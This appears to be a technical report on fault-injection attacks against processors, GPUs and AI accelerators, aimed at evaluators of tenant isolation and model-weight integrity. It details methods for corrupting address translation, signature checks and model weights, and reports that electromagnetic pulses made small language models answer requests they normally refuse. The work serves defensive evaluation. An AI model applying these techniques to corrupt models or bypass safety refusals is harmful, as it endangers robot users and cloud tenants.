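Most accesses skip the page-table walk because the TLB already holds the translation. A wrong TLB entry lasts only until the hardware discards it, but ECC on the GPU's memory cannot catch it because the error is not in that memory. A TLB entry also records which virtual page it belongs to, so a bit flip there could make the GPU apply one page's translation to another page.

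By contrast, a wrong entry stored in the page table has no effect while the TLB holds the old, correct translation. Lin and colleagues had to evict that translation before a changed entry took effect. If reads look normal after a test flips a bit in a page table, the test may have stopped too early. A driver that repairs a damaged entry must also clear the TLB, which may still hold the wrong translation.

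In *SecWalk*, Schilling, Nasahl and colleagues treat the MMU, the TLB and the stored entries as separate targets, and cite an experiment in which electromagnetic pulses changed translations on another chip. They point out that check bits on the addresses are not enough, because a fault during the table lookup can still replace the right physical address with a wrong one, so their design extends the protection to the lookup.

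Before allowing the access, the MMU compares the request with the entry's flags. A glitch during that comparison could make the MMU allow a single access it should have refused. Every stored value would be correct afterwards and the log would be empty, so an evaluator could detect the error only by its result.

The flags cover only the kind of access, and the entry has no field for the page's owner. NVIDIA's driver source lists 16 types of MMU fault, including invalid entries, forbidden writes and unsupported apertures. Judging by their names, none covers access to a valid page that belongs to another tenant. Tenants' memory therefore stays separate only as long as every base, pointer and frame number is correct.

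### From the physical address to the memory cells

The request then passes through the caches to one of the memory controllers on the chip, as *GPUThor* (2026) describes for NVIDIA cards with GDDR6. If an address bit changes there, the controller fetches an intact word from the wrong place. ECC that covers only the data would not detect this, since the word and its check bits still match. An evaluator should therefore ask the vendor whether the check bits also depend on the address.

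A misdirected read returns a wrong value once, or for as long as a cache keeps it. A misdirected write does lasting damage in two places, because it overwrites a word that should have stayed and leaves the old value where the new one belongs. The controller also has to send a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds so that each row is refreshed within 32 milliseconds. If a fault made it skip one command, some rows would go up to twice as long without a refresh, and their weakest cells might lose a bit.

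### Out to the host

The two-bit aperture field decides whether an access stays on the GPU. In a page entry, 0 means the GPU's own memory, 1 means another GPU's memory, and 2 or 3 means host memory. One flip can therefore send the read of a weight to another GPU or to the host. Lin and colleagues describe both 0 and 1 as GPU memory, but NVIDIA's document separates them, which matters in a server whose GPUs are linked. Directory entries encode the field differently, with 0 meaning invalid and 1 meaning GPU memory. One flip in a directory entry set to 1 either causes a fault or makes the MMU look for the next table in host memory.

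Once the access leaves for the host, the IOMMU is the last check. It lets the GPU reach some buffers that the driver relies on. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from such buffers without checking them.

The instance block contains another route to the host. One bit allows the GPU to search the host's page tables as well as its own, and a 20-bit number identifies the host process whose tables it should use. If a bit flip changed this number to that of another process using the GPU, the lookup could return a valid translation for the wrong process.

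In the other direction, the host's processor can write to GPU memory through a 1 MB window that bypasses the GPU's MMU, as described in *PRAMIN aperture mechanism*, a page of Linux driver documentation. The driver needs this window to create the first page tables. If a fault moved the window during that work, the driver would write correct tables to the wrong place.

### Boundaries that firmware sets

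In confidential mode, an H100 sets aside a protected region of its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. A hardware firewall therefore blocks the host from reading the region, and it also hides most of the GPU's control registers. One wrong bit in a register that enables the firewall or sets the region's limits could expose the region's contents without changing any page table.

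A small security processor checks the signatures on the firmware before starting the GPU System Processor. If a fault made it accept altered firmware, that firmware could set the boundaries anywhere until the next reset. Another processor, called SEC2, seems to create the protected region and turn on confidential mode, although an NVIDIA talk said the signature-checking processor turns on that mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues think security is the same either way, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but an evaluator testing for faults has to know which one to disturb and when.

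The GPU can also store the confidential-mode setting in a non-volatile memory chip and apply it at the next reset. A wrong value there would survive a restart, although attestation should reveal it.

NVIDIA's public documents show these processors in diagrams but leave their exact functions largely undefined, so the researchers worked out their roles by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. They also counted how many control registers the firewall blocked. An evaluator could repeat that count after each injected fault, because a change would show that the firewall had weakened even if no data had leaked. For MIG, the evaluator should similarly find out which registers assign memory to each partition, which firmware writes them, and whether anything reads them again later.

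### TPUs and other accelerators

The same steps apply to any accelerator that translates addresses, but the bit positions differ. Intel publishes the entry formats of its DG1 GPU for 4 KB, 64 KB and 2 MB pages, so an evaluator can draw up the same kind of table for it. For a TPU or another neural processor, the evaluator needs to learn from the vendor where the page tables are, what each bit of an entry means, and which errors the hardware reports. A simpler chip might give each program a start address and a length instead of page tables, which leaves far fewer bits to corrupt, but corrupting any one of them moves the boundary of the program's whole memory region.

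### Single points of failure

On an NVIDIA GPU, one wrong value in any of these places could break isolation or alter data, and no later check would be certain to catch the error.

| Place | What a wrong value could do | What ends the error | Does ECC on GPU memory help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-table base | Give access to another tenant's address space | The driver rewrites it and the GPU reloads it | Yes, if the instance block is there |
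| Directory pointer | Use the wrong table for 2 MB or more | The driver rewrites it and clears the TLB | Yes |
| Page entry | Select the wrong page or grant a right | The driver rewrites it and clears the TLB | Yes |
| TLB entry | Select the wrong page | The hardware discards the entry | No |
| Access check | Allow one forbidden access | The access ends | No |
| Memory controller's address | Read or overwrite the wrong word | For a read, a correct re-read; for a write, restoring both words | Only if it covers addresses |
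| IOMMU settings | Open host memory to the GPU | The host rewrites them | No |
| Firmware signature check | Start altered firmware | A reset with a correct check | No |
| Firewall or partition register | Open protected memory | Firmware rewrites it, or a reset | No |

A co-tenant who can only run code would use Rowhammer, which can change only values stored in DRAM. On the GPU, these are the first three rows of the table, where ECC can correct a single flipped bit. Someone with a glitching device or a coil can also disturb the logic and registers in the other rows. A robot or a confidential GPU can therefore pass a Rowhammer test with error correction on and still fail its requirement, because that test doesn't exercise the TLB, the access check or the firewall.

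## Voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults in general processors

Rowhammer changes only stored bits, so evidence about faults in an MMU, a TLB or an access check has to come from experiments that disturb the logic. Most of these experiments used general processors in phones, single-board computers and Intel machines. In one, an electromagnetic pulse rearranged a chip's address translations.

### Why a late signal becomes a wrong value

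A clock signal divides a processor's work into short steps. At each tick, storage circuits called flip-flops record one bit each. The logic between them then computes new values, which must reach the next flip-flops before the next tick. A value also has to be steady for a brief period before the tick, called the setup time. The chip works correctly as long as this holds for every path through the logic:

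> clock period > logic delay + setup time

Suppose the clock ticks every 1.00 ns and a path needs 0.90 ns, including setup time. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and a drop that slows this path by 15 percent makes it take 1.035 ns. The new value then arrives too late, and the flip-flop may record the old one instead. There is no error if the old and new bits are equal, so the same glitch can cause an error in one run and none in the next.

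| Case | Time the path needs | Clock cycle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.90 ns | 1.00 ns | 0.10 ns to spare |
| Voltage drop, logic 15% slower | 1.035 ns | 1.00 ns | 0.035 ns too late |
| One shortened clock cycle | 0.90 ns | 0.85 ns | 0.05 ns too late |
| Logic 6% slower and clock 5% faster | 0.954 ns | 0.952 ns | 0.002 ns too late |
| Short path, logic 15% slower | 0.575 ns | 1.00 ns | 0.425 ns to spare |

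A clock glitch causes the same failure by making the clock tick early while the logic runs at its usual speed. The fourth case combines two small changes that would each be harmless alone, so a chip that limits voltage and frequency separately can still allow a dangerous combination. The last case shows why a moderate disturbance affects the slowest paths first. The chip designer's timing analysis lists those paths, so an evaluator can ask the vendor whether the TLB lookup or the access check is among them.

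An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in one part of the chip, which can lower the supply voltage there and slow the logic, so that signals arrive late. *How to use EMFI on SoC* (Aboulkassimi, 2023) therefore classes electromagnetic pulses as local disturbances, and supply and clock glitches as global ones. A pulse can also cause a sampling fault, in which it corrupts a value that arrived on time by disturbing it just as the flip-flop records it. Running the chip more slowly gives late signals more time but doesn't prevent sampling faults, because the flip-flops still record at every clock tick.

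Both mechanisms may occur on the same chip. *Highlighting Two EM Fault Models While Analyzing a Digital Sensor Limitations* describes a sensor designed to detect sampling faults and built into an encryption circuit on a programmable chip. The sensor worked well at a moderate clock speed but missed some faults at higher speeds. Late signals would explain the missed faults, since a faster clock gives signals less time to arrive. A sensor that passes its test at one clock speed may therefore miss faults at another.

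### A pulse that rearranged address translation

*Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues, 2019) tested the BCM2837, the main chip of the Raspberry Pi 3 B. The chip has four Arm Cortex-A53 cores running at 1.2 GHz. Each core has small, separate level-1 caches for instructions and data, and all four share a 512 KB level-2 cache.

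The researchers used one core and no operating system. Their program counted to 2,500 in two nested loops. They divided the address space into 64 KB pages and set up the page tables so that every virtual address equalled its physical address, which made a wrong translation easy to spot.

After one pulse the program returned no result. The researchers halted the core through its debug port and made it translate one address after another. An evaluator who logged a crash and restarted the board would have missed the finding. *Do Not Trust Modern System-on-Chips* (Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides on the same experiment, lists 32 translations after the pulse. The table groups them and gives each page's starting address in hexadecimal, where one 64 KB page is 0x10000 bytes.

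| Virtual pages | Correct physical pages | Physical pages after the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0x000000 to 0x070000 | 0x000000 to 0x070000 | 0x000000 to 0x070000 |
| 0x080000 to 0x0b0000 | 0x080000 to 0x0b0000 | 0x000000 for all four |
| 0x0c0000 to 0x0f0000 | 0x0c0000 to 0x0f0000 | 0x080000 to 0x0b0000 |
| 0x100000 to 0x130000 | 0x100000 to 0x130000 | 0x000000 for all four |
| 0x140000 to 0x170000 | 0x140000 to 0x170000 | 0x100000 to 0x130000 |
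| 0x180000 to 0x1b0000 | 0x180000 to 0x1b0000 | 0x000000 for all four |
| 0x1c0000 to 0x1f0000 | 0x1c0000 to 0x1f0000 | 0x180000 to 0x1b0000 |

Eight pages kept their correct translation. Twelve mapped to the first page of physical memory, and another twelve mapped to a page 256 KB too low. The hardware treated all of these translations as valid, and a read at 0x80000 returned the data stored at physical address 0.

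An evaluator counting single bit flips in page tables on paper would not have predicted this result, because one pulse changed 24 translations at once. So many pages were mapped to address 0 that its contents matter. On an NVIDIA GPU, a page-table entry that is all zeros except for its valid bit also points to the start of memory. A simple precaution is to store nothing valuable at that address.

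The experiment had only one tenant, a program that could already reach all of the memory, so the wrong translations crossed no security boundary. The researchers could repeat the fault but couldn't control the new mapping, which was not always the same and was often invalid, so that accesses failed. Trouchkine and colleagues concluded that the danger was limited, and added "For now?" The result is evidence that a pulse can make an MMU return wrong but usable translations, but nobody has shown with this chip that an attacker can choose whose memory to reach.

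### Looking for the cause

The researchers' experiment on the level-1 instruction cache shows most clearly how they locate a fault. A pulse made the same program produce a wrong final count. They then stepped through the loops without another pulse and found that one instruction, which should have added 1 to the counter, still had no effect, so the fault had persisted. When they cleared the instruction cache, forcing the core to fetch its instructions again, the program worked.

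The fault places the wrong instruction in the cache. The pulse probably struck while the instruction was on its way there, because the researchers got this fault only after emptying the cache, which forced a reload. They could not read the cache directly to see what the instruction had become.

The same approach tested the simplest explanation for the wrong translations, which was that the pulse had corrupted the TLB. Clearing the TLB should then have restored the correct mapping, but nothing changed. The researchers next examined the page tables in memory. Their contents had shifted, and some entries and access flags were wrong, but the damaged tables did not match the translations the MMU was producing. Either the MMU was looking for its tables in the wrong place, or the clear command had missed part of the TLB. The slides call the cause "mostly unknown".

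A page-table entry on this processor takes 8 bytes, so eight entries fill one 64-byte cache line, and the errors in the mapping repeat every eight pages. In each damaged group, the second half holds the translations that belong in the first half. The data may have moved by half a cache line, but this is only a guess from the published numbers. It doesn't explain why reads through the first half succeeded, because Arm processors should reject an entry that is all zeros.

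A third experiment gives the guess some support. After another pulse, a slightly different program ran in an endless loop. Trouchkine and colleagues found its instructions displaced in memory in groups of 16 bytes, which is the width of the connection between the level-2 cache and external memory. The MMU's mapping had also changed, but not for the program's addresses, so wrong translation could not explain the displacement. They suggest that the pulse altered a few bits of the address during a transfer into the level-2 cache. In one variant of this fault, the level-2 cache and the level-1 data cache held different versions of the same data. They could not tell whether the pulse had affected several connections at once or whether one error had spread.

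The displaced groups were intact but in the wrong location, so ECC that covers only the data would not have detected the error. Pointer authentication, an Arm feature that attaches a keyed tag to an address held by a program, would not have helped against the MMU fault either. It protects the virtual address, which was correct throughout.

### What an operating system changes

The researchers also ran the counting program under Linux with the same pulse settings. For each setup, they scanned the whole package on a grid of 40 by 40 positions, with 27 pulses at each, and counted crashes. The sensitive area was larger under Linux and included the whole area that was sensitive without an operating system. They attribute the difference to the extra software and the additional parts of the chip that Linux uses.

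The kind of error also changed under Linux. Without an operating system, the researchers could not alter an instruction as it ran, and every fault they found was in the caches or the MMU. With Linux running, the program behaved as if the pulse had changed one or more of its instructions. The researchers suspect that corrupted caches caused these errors too. This is plausible because an operating system keeps switching between programs, so it reloads the caches far more often than a short loop does.

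In *Modern System On Chips Security Against Physical Attacks*, Trouchkine (2021) injected faults into a BCM2837 while it ran a program that repeatedly stored and loaded a value. About three quarters of the faults turned the load instruction into a copy from another register. In another quarter, the load used the address of the running code and so fetched part of the program instead of its data. He saw no fault in the fetched data.

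An ordinary program that executes a wrong instruction may read the wrong address, but the MMU still translates and checks that address, so the program stays within its own memory. A wrong instruction can break this isolation if it is in the kernel or in a driver that writes page tables. A wrong translation is more serious because it can give a program access to memory outside its own even when the program executes correctly.

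Trouchkine and colleagues conclude that the operating system weakened the chip, since changed instructions are easier to exploit than a scrambled mapping. One processor and one version of Linux are weak evidence for a general rule. But the comparison does show why an evaluator needs to test both a minimal program, which makes it possible to find the cause of a fault, and the full software, which alone shows what the fault can do in practice. Linux offers no reliable protection in any case. *Electromagnetic Fault Injection as a New Forensic Approach for SoCs* reports a successful attack on a function used by Linux's login system, on a 64-bit chip running at 1.2 GHz. The attack was meant to help investigators reach the hidden contents of phones.

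### Faults on the wires to memory

In *Faults in Our Bus* (NDSS 2024), Mishra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay aimed electromagnetic pulses at the wires between the processor and the memory chip on Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 boards, rather than at the processor itself. These wires carry both data and addresses.

Of 10,000 pulses injected while a program loaded data, 62 percent made the data arrive wrong. Twenty-seven percent of the wrong values were zero, and the rest had errors only in the upper 16 of their 32 bits. The stored data stayed intact, and later reads were correct.

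Another 10,000 pulses were applied while a program stored data, with the aim of changing the addresses it used. In 31 percent of cases, the program tried to use an address it had no right to access, and the system stopped it. The researchers never saw a wrong address that was valid for the program. They think this is because the lower 16 bits of an address are hard to change, and changing the upper bits almost always gives an address outside the program's memory.

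The memory protection worked here, since the MMU received an address it should refuse and refused it. Mishra and colleagues attribute the refusals to faults on the address wires. But the wires on the board carry physical addresses, which have already passed the MMU's check, so a change there should not lead to a refusal. The pulse may instead have corrupted a pointer on its way from memory to the processor, which then used it as an address. The program's behavior would be the same in either case.

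If a pulse changes a physical address after the check, the access can reach another program's memory without causing a crash. A test that counts only crashes would record this as "no effect". To detect it, the evaluator has to fill memory with known values beforehand and look for changes afterwards.

When Linux stops a program because of a refused memory access, it can save a copy of the program's memory to a file to help developers find the bug. Mishra and colleagues stopped three post-quantum cryptography programs this way, with a single successful fault each, and found the secret keys in the saved files. Two of the programs split their keys into random shares to defend against physical attacks, but they kept all the shares together in memory, so the file contained every one. A requirement that counts any reported error as a pass should therefore also specify who can read the error report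 and what it may contain.

The researchers also used data faults against Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal part and a protected part. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the protected part, is meant to accept only applications signed by the device's manufacturer. Its signature check returned zero for success and another number for failure. A fault that changed the result to zero made OP-TEE load an application that the researchers had signed themselves. The attack also worked on MyTEE, a hardened version whose page tables an attacker cannot change, because the fault altered the outcome of a comparison rather than the page tables. OP-TEE's developers added a second check of the result, and Mishra and colleagues found that it stopped the attack.

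Finding suitable settings took them more than a million trials on a test program, which an attacker could run in advance on another board.

A fault that makes a processor skip a write to memory can be as dangerous as one that corrupts the data written. Mishra and colleagues describe an older attack by other researchers, in which clock glitches made a machine skip some of its hypervisor's reads and writes to memory. The attacker could then use page tables that the hypervisor should already have released. ECC would find no error in such a table, because each entry was correct when the hypervisor wrote it and need not have changed since. A driver can guard against this by reading an entry back after deleting it, as long as the read comes from memory and not from a cache.

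### Attacks through a chip's own power management

Three groups turned the controls that let software set a processor's voltage and frequency, or the wiring behind them, against the chip's protected areas.

In *CLKSCREW*, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017) attacked a Nexus 6 phone without opening it. Trouchkine and colleagues describe them as taking control of the chip's energy management and changing both voltage and frequency. The attacker already controlled the phone's kernel, but TrustZone is meant to withstand that. By pushing a core beyond its safe limits while it ran protected code, they extracted an encryption key and made TrustZone accept code they had signed themselves. Because the phone's cores had separate clocks, the core running the attack could stay at a safe speed.

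*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar attack on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Privileged software could lower the voltage of Intel Core processors through an undocumented interface. Lowering it slightly caused errors in some multiplications and encryption steps inside the protected program, and the researchers used the faulty results to recover keys.

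Plundervolt also affected memory accesses. Programs often multiply to find an item's position in a list, and a wrong product sends the access to the wrong address. Correctly written code could then read or write outside its intended memory. The attack didn't need to corrupt address translation or permissions. SGX's access control still worked as designed, because it allows a protected program to use ordinary memory too.

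Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021), in *VoltPillager*, bypassed the software interface. On the machines they attacked, the processor sends voltage requests to a separate regulator on the motherboard. They attached a device costing about $30 to the wires between the two and sent their own commands to the regulator. This gave them better control over timing than software allowed, and they again recovered keys from SGX. They could also delay writes to memory, so that the processor briefly worked with old data.

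| Attack | Access it needed | What it broke | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLKSCREW | Control of the phone's kernel | TrustZone's secrecy and its signature check | Restrictions on software control of frequency |
| Plundervolt | Privileged software on the machine | Keys and correct computation in SGX | Intel updates that lock the voltage interface |
| VoltPillager | An opened computer | Keys and correct computation in SGX, with Intel's updates installed | None; Intel considers the attack outside SGX's threat model |

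Vendors have responded differently to software and hardware attacks. Mishra and colleagues report that vendors have restricted access to the software controls, and that Linux's frequency settings on the Raspberry Pi no longer permit the kind of overclocking used in CLKSCREW. Intel released firmware and microcode updates after Plundervolt, and remote attestation lets a customer check whether a machine has them. After VoltPillager, Intel replied that SGX was not designed to resist someone opening the case and tampering with the hardware.

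That reply leaves cloud customers unprotected against an operator who opens the case, as they are with confidential GPUs. An evaluator should find out who can set an accelerator's voltage and frequency, whether attestation covers those settings, and whether the board accepts voltage commands from anything other than the chip. A test showing that the accelerator resists software undervolting answers only part of this, since VoltPillager succeeded on fully updated machines.

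### How far the results carry over to large chips

The timing condition applies to a GPU as much as to a Raspberry Pi, but the success rates do not, because they depend on the board, the package and the software. Few published results cover a second processor in the same depth. Trouchkine, Bouffard and Clédière (2021), in *Fault Injection Characterization on modern CPUs*, applied their method to the BCM2837 and an Intel Core i3, and Trouchkine's talk adds the Raspberry Pi 4's chip. He found similar instruction errors on all three chips.

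An overview in the talk lists cache and MMU corruption for all three chips, but the talk gives faulted translations only for the BCM2837 and leaves a closer study of the other processors' internal parts to future work. The case that an accelerator's MMU could fail in the same way therefore rests on one chip and a general mechanism. This is enough evidence to justify testing accelerators for such failures, but not to estimate how often they would happen.

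**Power domains.** A large chip has several power supplies, and a glitch on one directly affects only the circuits it feeds. Disturbing the supply of the computing cores may therefore leave the memory controllers untouched. The many capacitors around a large processor also smooth out short voltage dips. But separate domains can also help an attacker, since CLKSCREW relied on disturbing one core and not another. The evaluator needs to learn from the vendor which supply and which clock serve the MMU, the memory controllers and the security processor.

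Trouchkine notes that electromagnetic injection works less well on flip chips, whose circuits face down. Large GPUs and server processors are flip chips. Many also have a metal heat spreader, which weakens a rapidly changing magnetic field, but the device's owner can often remove the spreader along with the heatsink.

A failed attempt to inject faults through a chip's package is weak evidence that the chip is protected. Mishra and colleagues held their probe over the Raspberry Pi's processor, could not make it skip instructions, and concluded that the packaged chip was not susceptible. Trouchkine and colleagues had already corrupted the caches and the MMU of a Raspberry Pi 3's processor with a coil over its package. The two groups used different equipment and looked for different effects, so we can infer little about other setups from one negative result.

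The attack on the Raspberry Pi's memory wires applies directly to accelerators with GDDR or LPDDR chips on the board. HBM's wires are inside the package, however, and a pulse strong enough to reach them may also disturb everything around them.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so an attacker can hardly predict which memory access a pulse will hit. Trouchkine and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because memory access times vary from run to run. They did not consider it much of an obstacle, since an attacker can repeat the pulse until one happens to land at the right moment. Memory transfers also last longer than steps inside a core, which makes them easier to hit.

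How much repetition helps an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the device keeps running after each failed attempt and an attempt takes one second, the average wait is less than three hours. If every failed attempt crashes a server that needs five minutes to restart, the average wait is about 830 hours. A slow restart may therefore protect a data-centre GPU better than its metal lid does, but only against an attacker who needs one particular access to fail. An attacker content to corrupt any weight or misdirect any read can target any of thousands of simultaneous accesses.

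## Voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults on GPUs and AI chips

Researchers have used voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults on accelerators to corrupt model weights and calculations and to change a chip's permanent settings. None of these experiments shows an accelerator's MMU returning a wrong address translation.

FATCAT, which appeared in November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence. Horvath and colleagues held a pulsed coil over two NVIDIA computers for robots, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor, and corrupted model data during both loading and use.

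### Pulses at the memory interface

On a Jetson, a weight leaves the memory package, crosses the board and enters the main chip through the PHY, the circuits at the chip's edge that send and receive memory signals. The researchers aimed at the PHY and the memory packages. They also listed the MMU, the caches and the memory controller as possible targets, but did not aim at them.

The experiments began with a program that filled memory with random values, had the GPU compute with them, and used checksums to find damage. A pulse over some parts of a memory package damaged about ten blocks of data, while a pulse over other parts damaged thousands. Most faults at the PHY were transient, but some damage stayed in memory.

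The memory is divided into parallel channels, eight on the Orin Nano and 16 on the Thor, and the weights of one layer may be spread across several of them. The researchers mapped addresses to channels so they could trace damaged data to a place on the board. An evaluator who skips this step could mistake one fault in one channel for many unrelated faults.

### Why a whole block turns random

The Jetsons' AES-XTS encryption turns each aligned 16-byte block of data P into an encrypted block C:

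> C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption with the secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit (exclusive or), and T is a value that depends on the block's position in memory. If a pulse changes some bits of C, and e marks the changed bits, the hardware later computes this, where D is decryption:

> P′ = D(C ⊕ e ⊕ T) ⊕ T

AES makes every output bit depend on every input bit, so even if e changes only one bit, about half of the 128 bits in P′ come out wrong. Neighbouring blocks still decrypt correctly because XTS processes each block separately. With no integrity check, the hardware passes the random bytes on as data.

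Because of this randomness, the researchers could not see how many bits a pulse had flipped or in which direction, and read faults looked like write faults. A second read from memory can distinguish the two, because it returns the correct weights after a read fault but the same wrong weights after a write fault, which corrupts the stored block.

The pulses may also have caused address faults that encryption concealed, since the wires to the memory carry addresses as well as data. If a pulse made the memory return an intact block from the wrong address, the hardware would decrypt it with the T of the requested address, and the result would again be random. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the pulses changed data, addresses or both.

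Encryption helps isolation here because a read misdirected on the wires returns unreadable data. But it would not help against a wrong address translation. The MMU translates the address before the encryption hardware acts, so the hardware would use the T for the wrong address. If all of memory shares one key, it would decrypt another program's data correctly.

### Loading a robot's model 163 times

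The robot experiments used a small arm with six joints and two cameras. An Orin Nano ran SmolVLA, an open-source model that turns camera images and an instruction into plans of 50 movement steps. The last part of the model, the action expert, refines each plan in ten rounds and rereads its weights each round.

The software copies these weights into GPU memory once, at start-up, and the researchers applied one pulse during each copy. A block damaged at this point supplies the same wrong values to every round of every plan.

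They loaded the model this way 163 times over eleven campaigns. The load or the first inference crashed in 1.2 percent of cases. Another 17 percent of loads, which works out to 27, left the weights corrupted, with one to six damaged blocks each. The researchers classified each corrupted load by the worst of its eight test plans. In 16 loads, that plan contained NaN ("not a number"). In nine, it was erratic and differed from the correct plan by 106 to 192 degrees. In the other two, it changed by less than 6 degrees.

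NaN was so common because the weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. An FP16 value whose exponent bits are all 1 is either infinite or NaN, and a random value has a 1 in 32 chance of this. The chance of at least one such value is 22 percent in a block of eight random values and 78 percent in six blocks. Some finite values also did harm. In one load, 16 weights that had all been below 0.05 in magnitude became values such as −7,756 and 3,672, and all eight test plans were erratic.

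The researchers also applied pulses while the model was running. The table compares the results as shares of all pulses, and its last row follows from the loading results. It leaves out pulses that changed no plan and loads that crashed.

| When the pulse struck | Plan contained NaN | Wrong but ordinary-looking motion | Change under 10 degrees | Erratic motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the model processed one camera's image | 17.5% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
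| While it combined images, instruction and joint positions | 16.3% | 3.8% | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| During the last refinement rounds | 24.8% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| While the weights were loading | 9.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

A pulse during operation spoiled one plan, and the arm was back on course within about two seconds even after the largest erratic motions. Damage from a pulse during loading lasted until a restart. The most common loading fault produced plans containing NaN, which make the robot's standard software stop, so the fault would leave the robot unable to work rather than dangerous. The researchers changed the software to drop such plans and carry on. When they let the arm move after a loading fault, every plan jumped by more than 10 degrees between two steps, and 83 percent of plans exceeded the joints' limits. A simple check on planned motion could have stopped these movements,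 but it would miss the ordinary-looking errors caused by pulses during operation.

Eleven of the corrupted loads left the robot acting on altered weights with no error reported, which the sample requirement for a robot forbids. The attacker must first remove the heatsink and provide other cooling, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger could do this in ten minutes. The 17 percent figure is also not the success rate of a pulse at a random spot, because the researchers had placed the coil where earlier tests suggested a pulse would damage only a few blocks. This placement also helps explain the range of one to six.

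### How the same damage affects other models

On the same boards, pulses also made small language models answer many requests that they would normally refuse.

The harm from one damaged block depends on how the model stores its numbers. Many compact formats store a group of small values with one shared scale factor, which limits how far a damaged value can change, although damage to the scale factor itself changes the whole group. Horvath and colleagues simulated random single-block faults in two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. With 8-bit integer weights, none of 5,880 faults made the output unintelligible. With bfloat16 weights, 17 percent of faults did so on Llama and 5 percent on Gemma. Compact formats limit the harm, but the faults still alter the weights, so a requirement that the weights stay unaltered fails with either format.

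Loading the weights can also spread the damage. The Thor's software converted them to an 8-bit floating-point format during loading and calculated one scale for each tensor, a large table of weights. A single damaged block could make the scale enormous and wipe out the whole tensor's contribution. Because of this conversion, an evaluator can't directly verify the weights in memory with a checksum of the file on disk.

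Software simulation reproduced the effects of these wiped tensors well. For 11 of 12 on Gemma, setting the tensor to zero in software produced the same answers as the real fault on at least 98 of 100 test prompts. Simulation was less accurate at predicting how often each outcome occurs. In one stage of the robot's model, 52 to 66 percent of the plans changed by real pulses ended in NaN, compared with 19 to 36 percent for simulated damage to one block. The researchers think real pulses often damage several blocks at once. Evaluators can therefore use software to study the effects of a known fault, but they still need hardware tests to learn which faults occur and how often.

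### The limits of the Jetson results

Horvath and colleagues describe the attack as hard to tune, with a narrow margin between a useful fault and a crash or incoherent output. The timing of calculations varies from run to run, and it varied more on the Thor, perhaps because the improvised cooling was inadequate and the chip slowed itself down. After a cold boot, the weights may lie at different physical addresses, so the attacker has to map them again. A failed attempt during loading also forces a restart, which can take minutes for a larger model.

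The researchers used developer kits as stand-ins for a locked product. They tested only boards with encrypted memory and left open whether unencrypted memory would make the attack easier or harder. They also did not evaluate the trial and error on the device that an attacker would need to find the sensitive parts of a proprietary model. The two boards lack HBM, and neither experiment included a second tenant whose memory a fault might have exposed.

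The researchers notified NVIDIA's product security team on October 9, 2026, and NVIDIA acknowledged the report on October 19.

### Faults from a GPU's own voltage and frequency controls

Earlier attacks on GPUs used software instead of a coil to cause faults. In 2020 Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli presented "overdrive", which *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes as the first non-invasive fault attack on a GPU. Software on the host set combinations of voltage and frequency outside the GPU's specification, which caused random errors in programs running on the GPU. The first target was AES encryption on an AMD GPU. A later version made a neural network misclassify images.

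*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to three NVIDIA consumer GPUs, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. The attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud machine's virtual machines, but cannot read the customers' memory. Because the hypervisor manages the GPU's power, the attacker can still disturb the customers' calculations.

Random faults on the GTX 1650 lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, from about 98 percent. The researchers then timed up to ten faults per inference to hit the most sensitive intermediate values. Average accuracy fell to 31 percent when they chose the targets for each image, and to 37 percent when they used the same targets for all images. In the journal version of the paper, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023) give the average accuracy loss as 69.1 percent, compared with 64.5 percent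 in the first version.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which describes an attack on "secure isolation". None of the faults gave one customer access to another's memory. The test cloud was a Windows computer running containers in place of virtual machines. Searching for sensitive values requires the victim's model, which the attacker is assumed to be unable to read, so the method suits public models better than secret ones.

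The faults violated the integrity of the computation, producing wrong results while the weights in memory stayed correct. A chip vulnerable to this attack would therefore still pass a requirement that covers only stored weights. Anyone who depends on correct results needs a separate requirement for the computation.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that an attacker can combine a low voltage with a high frequency while keeping each within its permitted range. They suggest that the GPU itself should enforce safe combinations of voltage and frequency, because a malicious hypervisor could bypass a limit in the driver.

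Researchers reported in 2021 that they could lower the voltage and raise the clock frequency of their cards through NVIDIA's management software. Current drivers may allow different changes on a data-centre GPU, so an evaluator has to try the controls on the exact card and driver version, once with a tenant's rights and once with an administrator's. The evaluator should test combinations of settings as well as the limits of each.

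### Glitches while a chip starts up

Even strict driver limits don't protect a chip from someone with physical access to the board. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes a voltage attack on the GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100 data-centre accelerator. The CMP 170HX is a cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same chip with most of its memory switched off. A researcher known as Kate disturbed the supply voltage during start-up, which let her blow fuses that NVIDIA had meant to lock. These fuses are one-time switches that record a chip's permanent settings.

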